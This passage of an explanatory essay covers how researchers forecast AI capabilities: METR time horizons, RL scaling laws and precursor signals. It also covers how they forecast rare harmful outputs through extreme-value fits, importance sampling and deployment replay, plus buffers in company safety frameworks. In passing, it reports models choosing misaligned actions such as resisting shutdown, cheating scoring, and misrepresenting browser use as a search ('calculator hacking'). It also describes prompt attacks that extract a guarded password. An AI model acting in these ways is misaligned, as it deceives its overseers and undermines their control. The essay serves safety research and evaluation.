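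A stable curve of this kind would help a regulator estimate what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute. But Zhang and colleagues compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they tested whether the limit stayed in place as methods improved, not whether the curve could be extended to models larger than any in the data. They also note that a new training method could raise the limit at every level of compute.

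The exception for mathematics is worrying because many attacks on software are just as well suited to reinforcement learning. A program can test whether an exploit worked, so an upper limit for hacking would probably behave more like the one for MATH than the one for GPQA.

### Forecasts that include reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained language models on mathematics and found a power law that predicted both how efficiently larger models would learn and, from a run's early stages, its final results. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites another study that predicted final accuracy from part of the reward curve. A developer could use such a fit to stop a run before it reached a certain score.

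*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), examines agents that learned two video games. The agents' game scores did not extrapolate well, because the size of a reward is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned. The researchers then compared pairs of agents on the same levels, recorded which one scored higher, and converted the results into Elo ratings like those in chess. In Craftax, a survival game, the rating rose by about 224 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held for up to 100 times the compute used to fit it.

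A better measurement made progress look smooth, as it did with wrong digits in arithmetic. But an Elo rating estimates how often one agent would beat another, so a developer who predicts the rating correctly still does not know what the agent will be able to do in the game. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, the best model size for a given amount of compute sometimes shrank as compute grew.

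These studies predict performance on the tasks used for training. A company that trains a model on ordinary programming would also need to know when the model will become able to break into computers, and none of these studies predicts abilities gained as a by-product.

### Signals inside the model

The nearest equivalent to damping in AI may be a structure that forms inside a model before the ability it supports. Induction, for example, is the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting C after "A B C A B". Before a model can do this, it usually develops a component that looks back at the previous token.

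*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured this component in 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The measurement gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, and almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Early, partial success at the task did not help predict when a model would gain the ability, which suggests that partial-credit scores may not give useful warning.

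Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. The rule predicted a 300-step range for the onset, which was correct for 10 of 10 wider models and 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. It raised no false alarms in models that could not learn induction. But when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in all 10 models that could not learn induction, and the rule raised a false alarm for each. Requiring a second signal at the same time removed these false alarms.

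Halving the learning rate more than doubled the interval between the warning and the onset, so the fixed figure of 975 steps also failed to predict the onset. A proportion worked better, because the warning typically came 84% of the way to the onset across 80 runs. On NASA's wing, the first adverse sign appeared at 375 knots or later, at least 82% of the way to flutter. In both cases, testers who left a margin much wider than 15% would stop before seeing the signal.

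These were very small models, and Howe knew in advance which component to look for. Researchers have no comparable account of what a model needs in order to design a pathogen or break into a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective, because researchers trained a model, found the mechanism and then looked for it in earlier copies. It calls forecasting of the broader changes relevant to safety "underdeveloped".

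In the survey's clearest example of a forecast made in advance, researchers used small models and partly trained copies of a larger model to predict whether the larger model would memorise a particular passage, which could be private. They considered a missed warning worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage. The same preference for erring on the side of caution applies in drug trials, but memorising a passage is much easier to define and check than the ability to carry out an attack.

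Finetuning is the more practical option for now, because developers can use it without understanding the mechanism. They could finetune a series of weaker models to exploit a defined class of software flaws, publish a prediction of the point at which ordinary models will gain this ability, and check it when they train their next model. This would create a dangerous ability early, but in a small model they could keep in a secure laboratory, much as a critical assembly lets engineers study a chain reaction at almost no power.

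A developer could also set the limit at the onset in finetuned models, without extrapolating to ordinary ones. This would normally err on the side of caution, since finetuning brings the onset forward. For a model with public weights it would be the right limit, because anyone who downloads the model can finetune it. The limit would still be too high if the developer's finetuning were worse than an attacker's.

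## Time-horizon trends: forecasting how long a task AI can finish

Finetuning can show when one chosen ability will appear, but only to a developer who has a series of weaker models to test. Forecasters outside the companies more often measure how long a task each model can finish and plot that length against the model's release date. METR introduced this measure, the time horizon, in March 2025.

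### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates. One of the harder tasks, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips. It takes people about eight hours.

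An AI model then attempts each task six times, with tools for running code. Reviewers look for runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring and correct the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

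GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. Those figures make *k* about 0.81, so the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute and a 10% horizon of about 34 hours. METR publishes neither. It explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, the estimates show how much the horizon depends on the success rate required. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised may need 99%, while an attacker who can keep trying may need only 10%.

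Retrying a failed task helps less than you would expect from these percentages. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the same tasks several times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, so they don't represent everything a person can do in two hours. The people METR times are also new to the project, so the fair comparison is with a freelancer or a new employee.

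### From seven months to less than four

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's first paper on the subject, found that *d* was about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. An exponential curve fitted those models much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Later estimates are all faster.

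| Models or estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's chart before November 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times |
| METR's chart of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last two figures are second-hand, from Newsroom America (2026), *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, and Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

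Going from a 2-hour horizon to a 16-hour one takes three doublings. That takes 21 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 10.5 months if each takes three and a half. A forecaster who kept using the old seven-month doubling time would therefore expect 16-hour models almost a year too late.

Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up with reasoning models rests partly on time horizons. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the logarithm of the horizon and to three other indices. It fitted each curve to only the earliest models, scored its predictions for later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their error over the following six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on the three measures that had sped up. But several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, and Epoch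 AI concluded that it could not pin down a growth rate. Those curves match the straight lines over the recent past but quickly diverge from them afterwards. The test also favors the two-line method, because a real forecaster could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any existed.

Errors in measuring how long people take on the tasks affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it treated the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

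ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Equal proportional increases in human time also may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that they do. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon would double several times within the easier range with little real improvement. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes.

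### When models outgrow the tasks

Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the results barely distinguish a time horizon of 15 hours from one of 50. METR had added longer tasks in January. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of METR's 33 models on the larger set, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Within weeks, the larger set was also nearly too easy to measure the best models.

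Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress if the horizon doubles every three and a half months. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The new model should have reached 6.4 hours at the old doubling time and 8.2 hours at the newer one. Both predictions fall inside the interval, so the measurement could not show which rate was right. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

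Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests cost more to build as models improve. For example, timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would use 4,000 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one person. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the next set would need tasks twice as long within four months.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks, with estimated human times, and some more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

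For one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at evaluation design, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

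This limits what the chart can show about AI that does AI research, the danger the update was meant to help assess. Besides programming, research requires choosing a question and recognising a worthwhile answer, and METR's scale in hours does not yet cover either.

### Long horizons and ordinary work

Models do less well on ordinary work than one might expect from their time horizons. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models performed worse on tasks from its own employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the software fixes by AI agents that pass the automatic tests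 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the time horizons forecasters infer for a given model are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasters' figures are calculated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR.

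Some of the gap could also come from employees' tasks that no model could complete. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection, but outsiders cannot inspect the company data needed to measure the effect.

A constant gap between tests and work would do little harm to forecasts, because the doubling time would be the same for both and only the starting point would differ. METR found something similar across different kinds of tests, where horizons all grew exponentially but from very different levels. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company cannot establish whether he is right, but they are a reason not to apply METR's doubling time to work unlike its tests.

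### Forecasts checked against later models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting test scores by fitting each one to older models and checking its predictions on newer ones, a procedure called backtesting. Two methods predict a score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then convert it into a score. That measure is either an Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on other tests.

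The researchers sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They then predicted each group from all the earlier ones, much as Epoch AI did. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts were based on models' release dates, which Pimpale and colleagues suggest reflect both larger training runs and better methods. They also warn that some of the periods they predicted lasted only two months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

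They then used release date and Elo to forecast how AI agents would score in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% for models with a simple set of tools and 87% for the best available setup. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they predicted a score of 0.73, on a scale where experts score 1.

By August 2025 the best SWE-bench score was about 75%, according to a comment under tdo's post. The score had to rise another 12 points in five months for the forecast of 87% to be right. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, had predicted 85% by the end of that August, which was about 10 points too high.

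Pimpale and colleagues gave ranges so wide that one result could hardly contradict them. Their 95% intervals ran from October 2025 to September 2027 for when models would reach 90% on SWE-bench, and from August 2025 to May 2033 for when they would match the experts on RE-Bench. These may be honest estimates of *e*, but a company could not use a range of nearly eight years to decide whether its next model was safe to train.

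The gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts is another reason for caution, because a test with simple tools may measure only about half of what someone else can get from the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with simple tools and 62% with the best public setup.

A forecast of the horizon itself had a clearer result. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end. She set her median above the trend, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40. By March, she considered the forecast much too conservative. If the working week in METR's November results means 40 hours, the best models reached her 80th percentile more than a month before the end of the year,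 and the long-run trend was too low by a factor of at least two.

### A useful trend with no point of failure

This is a respectable record for a method with no theory behind it. Horizons have grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 to a working week, and anyone who extended the trend in early 2025 would have correctly expected models to handle long programming tasks soon. A forecast off by about a factor of two after most of a year would barely meet the standard pharmacologists use for predicted drug exposure. Policymakers and companies can use such a forecast to decide when they will need harder tests or better security.

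The trend is much weaker as a basis for a safety margin. In 2026 it erred in the unsafe direction, with abilities arriving earlier than the long-run rate implied, and the rate may change again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the change, by the same summary. Outsiders cannot check this well, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, past doubling times were measured under conditions that no longer hold. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026.

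Calendar time is also a poor measure of how large the next step is. A pilot chooses the next airspeed, a reactor crew chooses how far to withdraw a rod, and an AI company chooses how much compute to use, which data to train on and how much reinforcement learning to add. A trend line based on release dates ignores these choices, so it gives the same forecast for a company that triples the size of its training run and for one that leaves it unchanged. Because the line describes the best models across the industry, it can suggest when some company will reach a 100-hour horizon, but not whether a particular training run will.

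METR uses extrapolation of the trend as only one source of evidence when it assesses whether companies could lose control of their AI. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also lists evaluations, real-world effects and information from the companies.

### From hours to a named danger

A time horizon shows how close AI is to a dangerous ability only if we know how long the dangerous task takes people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skilled intruders need 40 hours to break into a certain kind of company network, and that the best model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours on hacking tasks. The horizon must double three times to reach 40 hours. If it doubles every four months, then in 12 months the best model will have an even chance of breaking in.

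If the doubling time returned to seven months, it would take 21 months. If the horizon estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by about five months in either direction. The required success rate matters even more. On the curve fitted to GPT-5, the 10% horizon was about 15 times the 50% horizon. If this model's curve had the same shape, the model would already have a 10% chance of finishing tasks of about 74 hours, so an attacker who needed only one success in ten would not have to wait for a better model.

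To replace these invented numbers, evaluators would have to measure a horizon on hacking, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields. They would time skilled people on the whole intrusion in a closed copy of a network, and give each new model the best tools an attacker could build. Before testing a model on the full intrusion, they would record the success rate predicted from its horizon on shorter hacking tasks. After testing several models, they would get *e* from the differences between the predictions and the results, and *f* from the intrusion.

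The developer would still need to predict the next model's horizon from its training plan instead of its release date. This method would not work for some dangers. Making a biological weapon involves laboratory work that a model cannot do at a keyboard, so evaluators would have to measure how much the model helps a person. If the danger is AI research that speeds itself up, no single task of any length would show that it had begun.

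## Rare harmful behaviour: forecasting from small tests to wide deployment

Forecasters use time horizons and pretraining loss to predict what future models will be able to do. Once a model exists, its developer also needs to know how often it will misbehave, for example by giving dangerous instructions it was trained to withhold. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur every day when millions of people use the model.

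### The gap between testing and use

If a model misbehaves once in a million queries, a developer who tests it on 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over 100 million queries, the model will misbehave about 100 times. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which at the same rate would mean more than 2,500 failures daily.

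After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the actual rate of 1 in a million in this example. The developer would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

Developers can learn more from the same queries by asking each one repeatedly. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

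### Extending the line from the worst test queries

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it draws a particular behaviour from the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, measures this probability for every test query, including those that seem harmless. It then focuses on the largest values, because a few queries often account for most of the risk.

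The worst of 100,000 queries will usually be more dangerous than the worst of 1,000. To forecast how much more dangerous, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p*. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Among the highest scores, they assume that

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Only one query in *n* exceeds the score at which *S* is 1/*n*, so that score is

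*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Converting it back gives the forecast probability, *p*(*n*) = e^(−e^(−*ψ*(*n*))).

Under this formula, −ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion every time *n* rises tenfold. For example, in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% might have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has then shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in *n* shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The developer should expect 100,000 queries to include one that elicits the behaviour about 1 time in 60, although the worst query in the test elicited it only 1 time in 10,000.

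The small sample makes the fitted line sensitive to chance. If the top 0.1% had started at 10⁻⁵, the same calculation would give about 1 in 3,000. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the individual values came from. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln *S* is a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with pretraining, where loss falls as a power of training compute. Searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer.

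That justifies trying a straight line but doesn't prove that it will fit. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that even the ordinary bell curve has a tail that keeps bending on this plot, although the maxima of samples from it approach a Gumbel distribution.

### Forecasts checked against larger sets of queries

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers then calculated how likely four Anthropic models were to answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, so the longest forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as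 the fit used.

They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. This time they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives its assistant, and again used 100,000 versions.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

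| What they forecast | Error with the line | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful sentence for the worst query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Chance of at least one such sentence across all queries | 19 times | 330 times |
| Share of queries likely to draw out a key harmful word | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 12,500 times |

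An average error of a factor of 47 is less serious than it sounds, because many of these probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error for the worst query was below 0.02. A few very large misses also raised the average. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse cases.

A model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, so a smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key part of the instructions. The forecast for the worst query was typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test was the worst there would be. The forecast also correctly predicted 75% of the cases where no test query worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did. The experiment used only 10,000 queries per substance, so it is weaker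 evidence about long extrapolations.

Real deployment is much larger than any of these tests. One day of ChatGPT traffic is 2.5 million times as large as a 1,000-query test, a difference of more than six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect their forecasts to extend that far, since the line on a logarithmic plot needs to be only somewhat longer. But it would be more than twice as long as the longest line they checked. A developer could shorten the extrapolation by testing a million queries instead of a thousand.

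### A failure point measured in queries

Of the AI forecasts considered so far, this one comes closest to a flutter prediction. The failure is a named behaviour that a grader can recognise. The distance variable is the number of queries, which a developer can control by releasing a model to a few users first. The precursor signal is the rising elicitation probability of the worst queries, which developers can measure while the model still usually refuses. A theory suggests the shape of the curve, and researchers can check the forecast against thousands of real failures without damaging anything.

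They can even calculate a margin. In the example above, suppose the developer wants no query to work more than 1% of the time. The line reaches 1% at about 51,000 queries, which is *f*. If past forecasts have been up to ten times too low, the developer should stop when the line reaches 0.1%, at about 5,100 queries, a tenth of the deployment otherwise permitted.

Jones and colleagues do not calculate such an allowance and list uncertainty estimates as future work, whereas the flutterometer gave a lower bound on the flutter speed from the start. The value *p*(*n*) is also not an upper limit. Even with a perfect line, the worst of *n* queries exceeds *p*(*n*) about 63% of the time, because all *n* fall below a one-in-*n* threshold only about 37% of the time.

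Their forecasts of the worst harmful query were too low only 34% of the time, so they usually erred on the side of caution. Schwarzer and Niekum traced this to the fitting procedure. A line fitted to the ten highest scores in a small sample tends to predict too high a maximum, for almost any sample sizes a developer would choose.

### Queries that the test did not include

Forecasts can stop being conservative if the small test misses a whole way of making the model fail. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by telling a small model never to reveal a one-word password. Most of their prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, but a few contained computer-optimised attacks. They made these rare enough that a small test would almost never include one and a larger deployment almost always would. In a simplified illustration, the forecast put the worst prompt's chance of success at about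 35%, when it was actually about 93%.

The researchers then trained the model further to make its failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error of the forecasts about sixtyfold. Without safeguards, this training often made the model more predictable by making it less safe, so they blocked changes that would raise the risk of failure on any prompt. But the password model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers had invented its rare failures.

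Users may also reword a request after a refusal, but Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same fixed distribution. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An attacker who keeps the wordings that work best is no longer drawing from the distribution that the developer tested.

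Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, suggest that the scaling pattern may reflect the variety of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behaviour. If so, *a* and *b* describe the model and the prompts together, though a forecast for similar prompts can still be valid. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a different method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. Their estimates also varied substantially with the set of prompts, and they warn against treating these estimates as rates in real use.

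### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences because sampling thousands of answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x* and *q*(*x*) the altered model's, the estimate from *k* answers is

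(1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the harmful answers.

A failing answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates.

Pernice and Aranguri instead blended a model with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. As they moved the blend towards the original, the logarithm of the harmful-answer rate fell in roughly a straight line, which they extended to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer samples to identify the prompts that would eventually fail. A commenter on their post objected that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. If it mostly produces one kind of harmful answer and the original mostly produces another, the line will miss the second kind and the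 forecast will be too low.

Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of the altered one. They pause it partway through many answers, make extra copies of the answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and give each copy less weight so that the final estimate stays unbiased. All three methods require access to a model's internals or token probabilities, which outsiders usually lack for the leading commercial models.

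### Forecasting a new model from old conversations

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from few queries to many for one fixed model. Their extrapolation does not forecast how that model's successor will behave, just as the damping of one wing does not predict the flutter speed of another. In 2026, OpenAI tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave by replaying conversations from an older one, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Staff took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write its own. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

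OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5-series models. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the measured rates. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The models took replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as they did real ones.

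However, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as replay, because many rates barely changed. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

The worst error was an underestimate, which is the unsafe direction. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, and estimate that without these differences the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably remove many of these differences, but old conversations will be a poorer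 guide if a new model's abilities lead people to use it differently.

Replay also cannot measure the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect it to work for behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and replaying a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the selection, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their altered model. Replay still requires the new model to exist already, so the forecast can inform the decision to release a model but not the decision to train it.

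## Warning thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies use safety frameworks to prepare for models they have not yet trained. The frameworks name abilities that would call for stronger safeguards and describe how staff should detect when a model is close to having one. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on these frameworks.

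### A warning test and a buffer

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which is an ability linked to a particular harm. One of Anthropic's is the ability to give significant help with catastrophic chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Developers can't test for this by asking people to make a weapon, so they use an easier warning test, which a model should pass well before it has the dangerous ability. The gap between the warning test and the threshold is called the buffer. If it is too narrow, one model may fail the warning test and its successor may already be past the threshold.

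Anthropic's first policy measured this distance in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A model trained twice as efficiently counts as having twice the compute. Staff had to test again after every fourfold increase, and the warning tests had to leave a sixfold buffer before the threshold. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, the next test would come at 4 times its effective compute and the threshold at 6 times. Staff could therefore overestimate the buffer by a factor of 1.5 before a model could cross the threshold untested. In the inequality *x* + *s* + *e* < *f*, on a logarithmic scale, the step *s* is a factor of 4 and the allowance for error *e* is a factor of 1.5.

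To justify those numbers, Anthropic needed to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had no way to do this confidently. In one field, its tests were not designed to establish the buffer, and staff relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. The finetuning method of Snell and colleagues would not have covered a sixfold buffer either.

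Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how wide a buffer should be. The 2024 version asked staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using informal estimates of what further scaling would add. The change was more honest than keeping a number nobody could support, but it removed the one figure an outsider could have checked.

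### The frameworks now in use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. The first is the help with known weapons described above. The second is the ability to replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The third is having enough access and skill at subterfuge that an AI system could plausibly commit sabotage leading towards a catastrophe. The fourth is the ability to automate research, which Anthropic currently tests only in AI research.

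None of the four has a numerical buffer. Anthropic's policy says the company cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since February 2026, the policy has also separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

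OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, sets alert thresholds that should flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. An alert threshold must be far enough below the critical level to allow for how much models will improve before the next round of tests, so setting it well requires a forecast. Neither framework gives a formula for this gap, so each company has to use its own judgement.

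### What a forecast-based framework would require

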